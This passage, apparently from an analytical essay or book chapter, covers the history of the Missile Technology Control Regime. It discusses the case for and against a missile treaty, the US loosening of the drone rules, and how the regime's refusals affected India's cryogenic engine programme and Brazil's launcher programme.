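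Much of what outsiders know about the talks comes from Richard Speier, who joined the US Defense Department in 1982 to start its non-proliferation policy office and then helped to negotiate the MTCR. Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, tells the history from the inside. Vann Van Diepen, who later led American policy on the MTCR, warns in a foreword that the account reflects its author's own perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department". Speier gave his reasons for opposing a treaty in a separate essay, *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*

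### What the members agreed to refuse

The MTCR consists of a short set of guidelines and a long annex of controlled items. Its central threshold covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The negotiators took 500 kg as the minimum weight of a crude nuclear warhead, and 300 km as the distance that would matter in the most compact regions where a nuclear war might occur, chiefly the Middle East. Governments could also agree on and enforce the 300 km limit.

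Category I contains complete systems above the threshold, their major parts (such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets), and the factories that make them. The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" sales of these items, whatever the buyer's purpose. A member may approve a sale only on "rare occasions", and may not approve the sale of a factory at all "until further notice". Category II contains everything else in the annex, including smaller rockets and a wide range of dual-use goods, and members decide on these sales case by case.

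The Tomahawk cruise missile is clearly a Category I item, because it can carry 500 kg for more than 1,000 km. A government asked to sell Tomahawks starts with the presumption that it will refuse. To approve the sale, it needs a binding promise from the buyer's government not to modify, copy or pass on the missiles without consent, and it takes responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses them only for the stated purpose. In 2021, the United States decided to make such a sale to Australia.

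Unlike a Tomahawk, a batch mixer for rocket propellant is judged case by case. This industrial machine blends the ingredients of solid fuel, which could go into a short-range air-defence rocket or a long-range missile. The licensing official considers the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the mixer would add to them, the stated use and the risk that terrorists might acquire it. A buyer with a credible use may get the mixer after giving assurances. But if the official concludes that the mixer is for a missile meant to carry a nuclear warhead, the presumption of denial applies, as it does to the Tomahawk. Governments did not always control such equipment in the first place. In January 1989 a Pentagon official complained that he had tried for two years without success to get the US Commerce Department to control these mixers under the MTCR.

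In January 1993 the members extended the rules, which had covered nuclear weapons, to chemical and biological ones. Because these can fit on small rockets, the presumption of denial now covers a missile of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for such weapons.

Neither the missile control regime nor the nuclear group is based on a signed agreement. The 1993 text in the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* begins with a statement that the United States has "decided" to follow the guidelines, which leave each transfer to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

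### Why space launchers count as missiles

The United States wanted to control space rockets exactly like missiles, and the other six countries took a year and a half of negotiations to accept this. Bowen writes that they were reluctant because they would have to control civilian goods as well as munitions, would risk damaging relations with developing countries, and might disrupt legitimate joint space projects.

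A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way, and space launchers and missiles use interchangeable hardware, technology and factories. The United States therefore argued that if suppliers sold launchers freely but refused to sell missiles, a government could buy a launcher and replace the satellite with a warhead. Speier writes that all seven governments eventually "yielded to the laws of physics". He also thought that developing countries could do without their own launchers because they could buy launches commercially.

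In a 1995 estimate that Bowen discusses, American intelligence analysts gave some reason to doubt that space launchers and long-range missiles are so nearly the same. They wrote that converting a launcher into an intercontinental missile would involve obstacles "roughly as challenging" as building such a missile at home. A missile has to bring its payload back through the atmosphere to a target, which a satellite launcher does not do. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the estimate for presenting assumptions like this one as fact. The physical argument is sound for engines, stages and factories, but weaker as a claim that any country with a launcher also has a long-range missile.

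The guidelines state that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", as long as such programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. By the members' own reasoning, almost any large launcher programme could. The assurance therefore gives much more protection to countries that want satellites than to countries that want their own rockets, as India and Brazil did.

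### The case against a treaty

Speier granted that a treaty would be more durable than a common policy and could provide for verification, and that states without missiles would be more likely to support rules they had helped negotiate. He thought four disadvantages outweighed these advantages.

States that sign a treaty want assurance that it restricts them only where it says so. If a treaty banned missiles with a range above 500 km, a supplier could cite it to defend selling a 400 km missile, even though it should refuse the sale under the MTCR's guidelines. Speier called this "venue shopping". He pointed out that Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement were already objecting to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group as inconsistent with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

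The nuclear case supports his point, since the Movement cites the NPT against suppliers who ask for more than full-scope safeguards. But the nuclear suppliers can reply that nearly every buyer has promised not to make nuclear weapons. No treaty bans missiles, and *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) notes that no international agreement establishes a norm against missile proliferation or gives the MTCR a mandate. A country that buys a rocket engine for a missile therefore breaks no promise, and the MTCR's members are enforcing a norm the buyer never accepted. In 1997 Pakistan called the MTCR "a cartel formed by some industrialized countries" to serve their own security interests.

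**Treaty rules are rigid.** Speier regarded anti-tank and air-defence missiles as often stabilising, because they help a weaker state resist attack, and many components could go into either a "good" missile or a "bad" one. The guidelines therefore leave a lot to judgement. For example, governments share information "as necessary and appropriate". A treaty could hardly contain such a phrase without a body to interpret it, and that body would need inspectors, who might learn commercial secrets or pick up missile technology themselves. The founders knew how much staff time COCOM had spent reviewing exports to the Soviet bloc, and did not want another bureaucracy.

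This is a good argument for discretion, but only the members have that discretion, and they keep what they deny to others. Three of the founders had nuclear missiles and kept them all. In 1997 Ukraine's application was stalled because it would not give up its old Scuds. When South Korea joined in 2001, it agreed with the United States to keep its own ballistic missiles within the MTCR's limits. The United States raised the permitted range to 800 km in 2012 and removed all restrictions in 2021. None of this broke the guidelines, which govern exports and not what members build. The inequality would not have troubled Speier, who held that non-proliferation "accepts differences among nations" and that only disarmament requires equal treatment. Governments disadvantaged by those differences have little reason to share his view.

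**Controls weaken during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty.** The MTCR took more than four years to negotiate, the NPT about seven and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than ten. Speier argued that during treaty talks, the few officials who work on proliferation are busy negotiating, and governments avoid protesting about particular exports so as not to offend their negotiating partners. Sellers see this and hurry to complete deals before the new rules arrive. He admitted that the same thing had happened while the seven governments were negotiating the MTCR.

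A treaty would take longer to negotiate, but whether controls slackened in the meantime would be partly up to the suppliers. The seven reached an interim agreement two years before the final one, and suppliers could likewise keep their controls in place while they negotiated a treaty. Controls also failed when there were no treaty talks to distract officials. In the winter of 1987 to 1988 it emerged that West European firms were supplying Argentina's Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km, even though several of their governments belonged to the MTCR. Firms in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not joined, were helping too. Argentina called the rocket a satellite launcher, but American intelligence concluded in July 1988 that the project was meant to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

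Critics argue that rules made without consent invite evasion, and Condor II partly supports them. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq had made no commitments, so they were free to buy from any firm that would sell. But the sellers were the bigger problem, and most came from countries whose governments had written the rules or were friendly to them. The United States later tried to make up for the missing consent with sanctions. Under a 1990 law, it imposes them when one state outside the MTCR transfers controlled items to another, so two countries that never agreed to the guidelines can be penalized for trading with each other. It had used the law six times by early 1994, according to Ozga.

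**States without missile technology would demand something in return for joining a treaty.** Speier thought this had already happened with the NPT. In the early 1960s India and other smaller states had promoted a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons for their own security. Once the great powers joined the talks, the states without nuclear weapons asked for civilian nuclear technology in return. Speier called the result a "Faustian bargain", because some parties had used the treaty's promise of this technology to justify programmes that brought them within weeks of a bomb. In a missile treaty, states would ask for "peaceful" space rockets, so the treaty would spread the technology it was supposed to contain.

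He was probably right about the demand. But refusing all concessions leaves outsiders with no positive reason to cooperate, which Ozga lists among the MTCR's weaknesses. The members also came under pressure to make concessions without a treaty. In September 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that countries could keep their space rockets when they joined, and that the United States would consider helping members' launch programmes. Speier blamed Brazil's friends in Washington and predicted that a global treaty would bring worse concessions. The episode suggests that the demand comes from countries' wish to have launchers, and that an informal club has to deal with it too.

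Speier makes a strong case that a treaty would have been weaker than the MTCR as an export control. But his argument depends on a few suppliers being able to control the technology alone, which was roughly true of rocket parts in 1987. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, later argued that without a treaty behind it the MTCR could work only while its members controlled the key technology, and that they no longer did. As more suppliers emerge outside the club, its members increasingly need the cooperation of countries that had no part in writing its rules.

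### Proposals for a global ban

Soon after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, the Soviet Union and some Americans proposed a worldwide version of it. In 1992, American arms controllers suggested abolishing ballistic missiles altogether, and in the mid-1990s Canada proposed a narrower ban. All three proposals would have applied the same rule to every country.

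| Proposal | What it would have banned | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Global INF Treaty | Ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles launched from ships or aircraft, shorter-range missiles, space launchers |
| Zero Ballistic Missiles | All ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles, space launchers |
| Canadian proposal | Ground-launched ballistic missiles with ranges of 300 to 5,500 km | Cruise missiles, space launchers |

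A Canadian official told Speier that the MTCR was an ad hoc response and that the solution was "enduring rules of international law". On cruise missiles, the official said that Canada had to "stick to what is doable". Speier reviewed the proposals and found that each left a gap for space launchers. The plan for zero ballistic missiles would even have offered launcher technology to every country that signed, which was the inducement he had predicted.

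The nuclear powers had their own reasons to dislike these plans. A complete ban would have taken away their submarine-launched missiles, which Speier considered the most survivable part of their deterrent. It is therefore hard to know whether the proposals failed more because of the loopholes or because equal rules would have required the strongest states to give up the most.

Other proposals were meant to meet the demand for technology directly. Ozga describes a World Space Organization that would inspect launches and an international clearing house for dual-use exports. She favoured a binding agreement with clear rules, a way to settle disputes, and guaranteed access to technology for countries with peaceful programmes. This would have answered most of the outsiders' complaints, but inspectors would have had to tell peaceful rocket programmes from military ones, which the MTCR's founders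 did not believe was possible.

No binding treaty has followed. In 2021 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, opened the MTCR's annual meeting by acknowledging this and calling for an inclusive dialogue on missiles, according to NTI.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

In November 2002 governments adopted a compromise, the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. It grew out of discussions among the MTCR's members, but any state may subscribe. Subscribers promise restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. They also publish a yearly declaration on their missile and space launch policies and notify one another before launches.

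The Code began with 93 subscribers and now has more than 140, about four times the MTCR's membership. Developing countries also help run it. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026) reports that Uruguay handed the chair to Jordan in May 2026, and that the two formed the Code's first steering trio with Ghana, which is due to chair next. None of the three belongs to the MTCR.

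The Code's drafters asked for little in order to attract so many subscribers. The Code is not legally binding, bans no missiles and provides for no inspections. It does not cover cruise missiles or give subscribers a right to rocket technology. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed out. The Acronym Institute judged that the Code and the MTCR together were not enough to halt the spread of missiles.

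The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), told the Code's annual meeting that it had counted more than 25 North Korean ballistic missile launches since the start of that year, and condemned Iran's deliveries of ballistic missiles to Russia. In the summer China tested a submarine-launched missile that came down about 300 km from Tonga. It warned several countries beforehand, although it had never signed up to the Code's notification rule. A month later 41 governments, mostly the United States and its allies, issued a joint statement on launch notifications at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) notes that Indonesia and others also supported the call. At least on launch notifications, a rule that applies equally to every country has some appeal beyond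 the United States and its allies.

### Which missile programmes slowed down

Bowen concluded in 1997 that the MTCR had slowed missile proliferation "dramatically" by making it more expensive and politically damaging. The best example is the Condor II missile project. At their first policy meeting, in September 1988, the members agreed on the need to restrain it, and Argentina later dismantled it and joined the club in 1993. Ozga also credits the MTCR with getting two Brazilian missile families cancelled, delaying India's programme, and holding up Chinese missile sales to Pakistan.

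It is difficult to say how much of this the export controls did on their own, because nobody can observe what these countries would have built if suppliers had sold to them freely. Speier thought Argentina gave up Condor partly because Washington then expected applicants to end such programmes before joining, so the prospect of membership mattered as well as the lack of parts. He also said that Brazil's launcher programme was short of money.

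Missiles continued to spread, including from suppliers outside the MTCR. In 1988 it emerged that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km. North Korea built up its own missile industry and helped other countries with theirs. Brockmann and colleagues report that, by SIPRI's count, 13 states exported newly made missiles with ranges above 280 km between 1987 and 2021, and only eight of them belonged to the MTCR in 2022. All nine countries with nuclear weapons now have missiles of considerable range to deliver them.

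The controls seem to have worked best against governments that needed Western parts and wanted good relations with the West. They did much less against governments that had another supplier or were willing to accept isolation. American intelligence relied on the MTCR in 1995 when it predicted that no new country would have a missile able to reach the contiguous United States or Canada within 15 years. A panel led by the former CIA director Robert Gates thought that this placed "too much of a burden" on a voluntary arrangement. No new country had such a missile within the 15 years, but North Korea tested an intercontinental one in 2017. This evidence suggests that the MTCR delayed the spread of missiles, as Ozga had said it could.

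### Changing the drone rule

Formally, all 35 members must agree to any change to the guidelines or the annex. But a powerful member can change a lot without that agreement, as the treatment of large drones shows.

The threshold of 500 kg and 300 km covers unmanned aircraft, so large military drones fall into Category I. The United States found this increasingly inconvenient as China sold drones to customers that Washington had turned down. It proposed a change to the other members in March 2018, but the proposal stalled, mainly because Russia objected.

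On 24 July 2020 President Donald Trump's administration unilaterally announced that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones as Category II if their top speed was below 800 km per hour, although the guidelines make no exception for slow aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that this removed the presumption of denial for aircraft such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford defended the policy as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial.

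President Joe Biden kept the policy and, on 3 January 2025, loosened the controls on Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for "certain partners with strong export control systems". The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department now reviews requests for drones much as it does those for manned fighter aircraft. The change immediately cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9 drones, Al-Monitor (2025) reported.

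The comparison with fighters matters because the guidelines do not cover manned aircraft. When the Reagan administration announced the MTCR in 1987, an official explained that the world had traded military aircraft for decades, in sales worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and that similar controls on them were not feasible. The United States moved drones into a category that the founders had exempted largely because the market was too big to control when it reviewed them like fighters.

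American officials had reasonable arguments for the new policy. Drones had become common weapons, and refusing to sell them did little good if the buyer could get them elsewhere. An unnamed official told Reuters that the policy would stop the United States "ceding that space to Turkey and China". But Turkey is a member of the MTCR, so part of the competition came from inside the club. The founders had designed the club to keep members from gaining a commercial advantage over one another. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further than the officials did. It argues that spreading American missiles and drones to selected countries is now part of the solution, and calls for reform to overcome the presumption of denial.

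Brockmann and colleagues describe the international response in 2020 as muted, and found no sign that any member had publicly questioned the American decisions on South Korea's missiles or, in 2021, on Australia's Tomahawks. The clause about "sole and sovereign judgement" gives the other members little ground for complaint. A party to a treaty can also reinterpret it, but the other parties can then hold that party to a text it has ratified.

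This history weakens Speier's comparison. He feared that a treaty would dilute the MTCR's restrictions to win over developing countries. But it was the United States that weakened the restrictions on drones, to win sales and influence. Countries that had heard for years that physics ruled out exceptions could fairly ask why the United States now made an exception for the Reaper drone.

### Members and adherents

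The Missile Technology Control Regime has 35 members, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa as well as most Western states. The only member admitted since 2004 is India, which joined on 27 June 2016, eight months after Italy vetoed its application. China applied in 2004 and is still waiting, because the United States and others consider its export controls too weak. Brockmann and colleagues found that Russia had refused every applicant from the European Union or NATO since Bulgaria joined in 2004, which held up at least nine EU states, and that Turkey had blocked Cyprus for years. A country can meet the published criteria and still be kept out because of a dispute unrelated to missiles.

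Since 2014 such countries have been able to become formal adherents. An adherent writes to the French foreign ministry, which handles the club's correspondence, and commits itself to the guidelines, the annex and all later changes to both. It needs nobody's approval. In return it can receive briefings on changes to the annex, meet the chair and propose amendments, but it has no access to the members' shared intelligence. Some governments see this as "second class membership" and worry that accepting it would mean never becoming full members.

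By July 2026 Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia, which had all wanted to be members, had become adherents. In the decade to 2022, the MTCR's chairs made more publicly reported visits to Pakistan than to any other country. Pakistan says it already follows many of the guidelines voluntarily, but it has not become an adherent.

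## Rocket technology refused to India and Brazil

India and Brazil are now members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), but in its early years they were among its main targets. Both wanted to launch their own satellites, and they lost foreign suppliers because the club's rules treat space launchers as missiles. India spent twenty years building its own version of the engine it had been refused, and joined the club only after that engine had flown. Brazil cancelled its missile programs but kept its launcher program, and joined in 1995.

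### A contract with the Soviet Union

In the 1980s the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) was developing a rocket to launch satellites of about one tonne. India's communications satellites weighed two tonnes and needed a much higher orbit, 36,000 km up. The simplest solution was to replace the rocket's last two stages with one cryogenic stage, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. These propellants are very efficient but hard to handle, because hydrogen is liquid only below −253°C.

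ISRO could have started on this technology much earlier. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, a French company offered ISRO its cryogenic engine for 10 million rupees in the mid-1970s, but ISRO declined so that it could concentrate on another engine. In 1983 a study team recommended an Indian design. ISRO hesitated for several years and then chose to import, because it estimated that developing its own engine would take 15 years and buying one would take six. By then France wanted 10 billion rupees, a thousand times the earlier price. Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed.

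The Soviet Union was willing to sell, and in January 1991 its commercial space agency, Glavkosmos, signed a contract with ISRO for 2.35 billion rupees, or about $128 million. India would get two flight-ready stages, an option on three more, and the technology to make them itself. Bowen dates the signing to late 1990, but India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, later told parliament that the agreement was from January 1991, in a statement quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

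In November 1990, two months before the signing, the US Congress had passed its law requiring sanctions for trade that broke the MTCR's rules. The debate at the time suggests that Congress did not write the law with India in mind, although The Week claims it did. Ozga quotes Representative Howard Berman, who helped write the law, complaining about Western companies' help with Iraq's missiles.

S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launcher office, saw the danger. He later said that the deal "clearly violated" the MTCR's provisions and that American sanctions were inevitable. He doubted that the Soviet Union, in its political and economic state, could withstand the pressure. He recalled that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me."

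### Sanctions on India, payments to Russia

Russia inherited the contract when the Soviet Union broke up, and it changed its mind about the deal repeatedly in the spring of 1992. Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan* reports that President Boris Yeltsin suspended the transfer on 18 April and that Russia promised ten days later to resume it. Russia and India called for an international inspection to show that the deal complied with the MTCR. Ozga writes that the United States did not respond to the proposal but sent its own team to Russia.

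On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed a two-year ban on licensed exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and government contracts with them. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) called the MTCR guidelines "the international standard for such matters" and reported that all MTCR members considered Glavkosmos's deal with ISRO inconsistent with them. The MTCR then had about twenty members, nearly all of them Western. India had never accepted its guidelines, but the Soviet Union had accepted them in June 1990, so only the seller could be accused of breaking a promise.

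The sanctions also went further than the rules they enforced. In August 1992 Berman and Senator John McCain, who had also helped write the law, objected to refusing export licences for goods with no use in missiles. They noted the measures against ISRO had confused American exporters.

In June 1993 the United States prepared sanctions on more Russian companies and gave Moscow until 15 July to settle. On 15 July Russia agreed to sell India finished engines without the technology to make them. The next day a Russian official handed India's ambassador a paper invoking force majeure, the clause that excuses a party when unforeseen events prevent it from fulfilling a contract. ISRO's annual report dates the formal suspension to October.

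Russia profited from this. In September it signed agreements with the United States that brought it $400 million over four years for work on the space station and let it launch nine Western communications satellites by 2000. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space*, a report from the technology office of the US Congress, gives a higher figure, nearly $650 million in purchases for the fiscal years 1994 to 1997. India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reports that Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian space agency, had told Russia's parliament that good relations with the Americans would bring in about $600 million and the Indian contract only $350 million. His Indian figure is far above the $120 million to $132 million that Indian publications give for the contract, perhaps because he counted later orders.

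India got two extra stages and two mock-ups for the original price, and could buy three more stages for $3 million each. When the two sides later switched the contract from rupees to dollars, its cost in rupees nearly doubled. The United States compensated the seller for complying with the club's rules, while India lost the technology and paid more for the hardware, so Indian officials had little reason to see this as a neutral security measure.

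### Whether the engine was a missile engine

The sale clearly broke the MTCR's rules. The strictest category includes liquid-fuel engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burn time) of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds, if they are usable in rockets above the club's threshold. An engine of the Russian design produces 73,500 newtons of thrust for about 720 seconds, a total impulse of about 53 million newton-seconds, or 48 times the limit. Large space launchers are above the threshold, so the rule covers their engines whatever fuel they burn. A Glavkosmos official said the agency had used the guidelines when it drew up the contract, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

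India had the better case on whether the engine was dangerous. Sixty scientists, many of them American, pointed out in 1993 that liquid hydrogen cannot be stored in a rocket and that no country had ever powered a ballistic missile with it. Without stored fuel, a rocket cannot stand ready for launch as a missile must. India also already had an engine better suited to missiles, the Vikas, its version of the French Viking, which it had built under licence since the 1970s. The Vikas uses propellants that can be stored at ordinary temperatures. A government that wanted a large liquid-fuelled missile would probably have started with that engine.

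The American concern was narrower than the public argument suggested. Frontline, citing the same congressional office, reports that Washington cared mainly about possible military uses of the technology, rather than the engines themselves. Engineers who learn to make high-speed pumps and join rocket stages can apply those skills to missiles. India had given some grounds for this fear. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who led the project for its first satellite launcher, was running its guided missile programme by 1991. He said one of the programme's aims was to combat the MTCR.

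The 1993 compromise fits this narrower worry because it withheld only the means of production. It also weakens the claim that the rules left no room for distinctions. Complete rocket stages are in the same strict category as complete missiles, yet the United States accepted the sale of seven stages to a country outside the club. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to the same compromise for ballistic missile stages.

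Indians often add that American companies had bid for the same work. *How US sabotaged India's space programme* (2023), in the nationalist weekly Organiser, says the United States offered India the same technology at a higher price. Swarajya's *Chandrayaan-3* says General Dynamics offered the RL-10 engine in 1988 for $800 million, subject to a government veto on the technology. But the Indian writer Thakur reports that the United States declined to share the engine. Swarajya's prices are also doubtful. It puts the French offer at $1.2 billion, while Frontline's figure of 10 billion rupees is about $545 million at the exchange rate of the Russian contract. A company may well have made an offer, but there is no good evidence that the US government would have licensed the technology, so the charge of hypocrisy is unproven.

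The suspicion that Washington wanted to keep a competitor out of the launch market is slightly better supported. Koptev told parliament that cancelling the contract would remove a potential rival to both Russia and the United States. His remark is better evidence of Russian motives than of American ones, but the suspicion was reasonable because the Americans were negotiating with Russia over launch prices and missile controls in the same months.

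### Twenty years to fly an Indian engine

U. R. Rao, ISRO's chairman, called the MTCR "blatantly discriminatory" in July 1992 but thought the sanctions might help India by strengthening national resolve. A year later he told The Hindu that a rocket with an Indian-made cryogenic engine would be ready in about four years, while his engineers were privately saying ten. In April 1994 the government approved a project to copy the Russian stage. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reports that the project had a budget of 3.35 billion rupees ($108 million) and a deadline of the end of 1998.

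The engineers were too optimistic as well. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) describes the engine's tests and flights. The first full-size engine caught fire in February 2000 and ran for only 13.7 seconds. The first successful ground test came two years later, and engineers tested the whole stage for its full duration in November 2007. The engine first flew in April 2010, when a fuel pump stopped and India lost the satellite. On 5 January 2014, the engine put a satellite into orbit.

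Accounts differ on how much technology India received before Russia stopped the transfers. Bowen cites a report that Russia continued them after its agreements with Washington and completed 60 to 80 per cent. According to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, Indian scientists said in 1993 that they already had the drawings. But in Frontline's interview *Will be able to repeat the success* (2014), S. Ramakrishnan, who directed the ISRO centre that built the engine, said "There was no technology transfer". He also said that Indian firms made the engine from drawings based on Soviet documents.

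These statements are compatible if the documents arrived without explanations. Ramakrishnan describes Russian-language papers full of ambiguities and a seller that refused to clarify critical parts, such as the valve that meters liquid oxygen. He thought the Russians wanted to keep ISRO as a "tied customer" for finished stages. He said someone else's design is harder to follow without the "know-why". The refusal worked mainly by stopping Russian engineers from explaining the design to Indian engineers, which no list of controlled goods would show.

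The finished Russian stages were a poor substitute for the technology India had been refused. India's larger rocket first flew with one in April 2001, five years later than planned. By 2014 it had used six of the seven stages, and only two of those launches had succeeded. The Russian stage caused two of the four failures, and Indian booster motors caused the other two.

The MTCR was only partly to blame for the delay. The government had approved development of ISRO's own engine design in November 1990, but ISRO abandoned it after signing with the Soviets. By ISRO's own estimate of 15 years, an Indian engine begun in the late 1980s would have been ready soon after 2000. The refusal probably set India back mainly because it came after ISRO had committed to a foreign design, so its engineers had to finish a complicated engine that they had not chosen for its simplicity.

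### Brazil's launcher and its missiles

From the 1960s, Brazil developed the Sonda series of small research rockets with American help. In 1979 it set up a programme to build satellites, a launcher called the VLS and a launch site at Alcântara, near the equator. *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) explains why foreign governments distrusted the programme. The armed forces chief of staff chaired the commission that ran it, and an air force centre was developing the launcher. In the mid-1980s two Brazilian firms started work on ballistic missiles derived from the Sonda, with ranges of 150 to 1,000 km. Brazil had a parallel programme to develop a nuclear weapon, and its engineers had reportedly helped Iraq to extend the range of its Scud missiles.

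In 1989 Arianespace, the European launch company, offered Brazil the Viking engine and the ability to manufacture it, hoping to win a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites. France had licensed the same engine to India before the MTCR existed. The United States objected to the sale, as did British and Canadian officials at the MTCR's meeting that December, and France eventually dropped it. The technical case against this sale was much stronger than the one against India's hydrogen engine, because the Viking burns storable fuel and Brazil had already turned civilian rockets into missile designs.

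But American policy was inconsistent. In 1990 Brazil sent rocket casings to the United States for heat treatment. The Pentagon considered the work a violation of American policy, but the State Department got seven of the casings returned to Brazil, partly to avoid weakening President Fernando Collor, who favoured non-proliferation. In 1992 Washington put the VLS on a public list of missile projects. The Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1992) sent the text home, which ruled out American exports for any Brazilian launcher but praised Brazil's recent progress. An American attaché told the Brazilian Foreign Ministry that the decision had not been unanimous and that Congress had largely demanded it.

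The embargo certainly hurt the VLS programme. A 1992 Pentagon study found that the rocket lacked navigation and control technology in particular, and Bowen writes that the programme came to a virtual standstill. In private, Brazilian officials also blamed domestic problems. A 1990 Foreign Ministry cable attributed the delays to shortages of money and staff in the 1980s as well as to the MTCR's restrictions. The embargo therefore seems to have stalled a programme that was already in trouble.

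### The price of Brazil's membership

Brazil met the club's demands in stages. In February 1994 it created a civilian space agency and announced that it would follow the MTCR guidelines. In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil no longer had or intended to make long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction. In early October Brazil passed an export control law with penalties that included prison. The members approved Brazil's entry on 11 October 1995, on condition that it had ended three missile projects. Brazil kept the VLS and could now import parts for it from other members.

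Speier saw this case as a warning against a global missile treaty. He argued that the Clinton administration had in effect proposed to "gerrymander" the club's rules for Brazil alone. Argentina had dismantled its Condor rocket and South Africa was giving up its launcher, so Argentine commentators asked whether their country should have kept a civilian version. Speier thought India or Israel would extract far more concessions than Brazil had.

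Brazilian diplomats described the same process as a fair exchange. In a cable written after a visit by Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) called the space programme possibly the most delicate point in the talks. It said the two countries' understanding now had to bring "specific benefits", once Brazil had ratified its nuclear safeguards agreement and passed an export law. It added that the Americans had suggested an exchange of letters to formalise the "compensations" due. If the cable is accurate, the bargaining that Speier blamed on Clinton began under President George H. W. Bush.

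Speier was right that Brazil wanted something in return, and the complaint about Argentina and South Africa is fair. But the exception did not benefit Brazil alone. Bowen reports that Russia joined in 1995 without giving up its long-range missiles, and that American officials hoped the new policy might also attract South Africa, and perhaps India and Israel. Brazil also gave up real projects in exchange, and Bowen compares the arrangement to the bargain in the NPT.

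The embargo was one of several reasons Brazil changed course. Bowen traces the change ultimately to the return of civilian rule under the 1988 constitution. He also cites better relations with Argentina, the embargo's effect on the VLS, and Brazil's hope of a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. The embargo gave Brazil a reason to negotiate, and the other changes had made its missiles easier to give up.

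Brazil gained less from membership than it had hoped. Its VLS rocket never put a satellite into orbit, and in 2003 one exploded at Alcântara and killed 21 people. In 2009 the US State Department was still refusing to let a Ukrainian rocket launch American satellites from the site until Brazil ratified an agreement on protecting American technology that it had signed with the United States in 2000 (State Department 2009).

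As a member of the MTCR, Brazil has sometimes spoken for countries outside it. Before hosting the group's annual meeting in 2009, Brazilian officials told American diplomats that they wanted to discuss admitting more states. According to an American cable on the news site Scoop, Brazil felt obliged to help Chile, a fellow South American country, take part. Chile is still not a member. Asking to admit one more country was also a milder demand than asking to change the rules.

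### India joins on its own terms

India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 with the support of the United States, which had sanctioned its space agency 24 years earlier. By then India had its own cryogenic engine and a large missile arsenal, and it gave up neither. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had already made an exception for India in 2008. As a member of the missile regime, India can block applications from China or Pakistan and changes to rules that it used to call discriminatory.

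The refusals had not made India more restrained about missiles. In March 1997 its prime minister, Deve Gowda, denied that the country had ended its Agni missile programme. Bowen thought the embargo had considerably delayed India's missiles, but noted that India had learned to make much of the forbidden technology itself. Self-reliance came late and was expensive, but it put India in a far better position to negotiate than Brazil had been in. A country watching both cases might conclude, contrary to what the club intended, that it should build the technology first and join later.

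Resentment has outlasted the restrictions. When India's rocket was chosen to launch a joint satellite with NASA, the Times of India recalled in its headline that the United States had once "grounded" it, as The Wire noted. The two countries still cooperated, and the rocket launched the satellite in July 2025.

Indian scientists warned in 1993 that governments restricting rockets could restrict Indian satellites next. That July, a report by the UN Secretary-General, which Ozga quotes, said that many countries saw supply controls such as the MTCR as inequitable, and called for rules that were "non-discriminatory and generally acceptable". The Week's 2026 article, however, argues that the failure was ISRO's "own doing", because ISRO had always known the risk of embargoes and should have read the MTCR's rules before it signed.

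## The Australia Group beside the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Countries that want chemicals can accuse a supplier of breaking a treaty. India and Brazil could not do so over rocket technology, because no treaty entitled them to it. Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and opens chemical plants to international inspectors. Its parties also promise each other trade for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group, the supplier club for chemical and biological goods, began before the convention and carried on after it took effect in 1997. Its members still require licences for exports to countries that have made the same commitments.

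### How the group began

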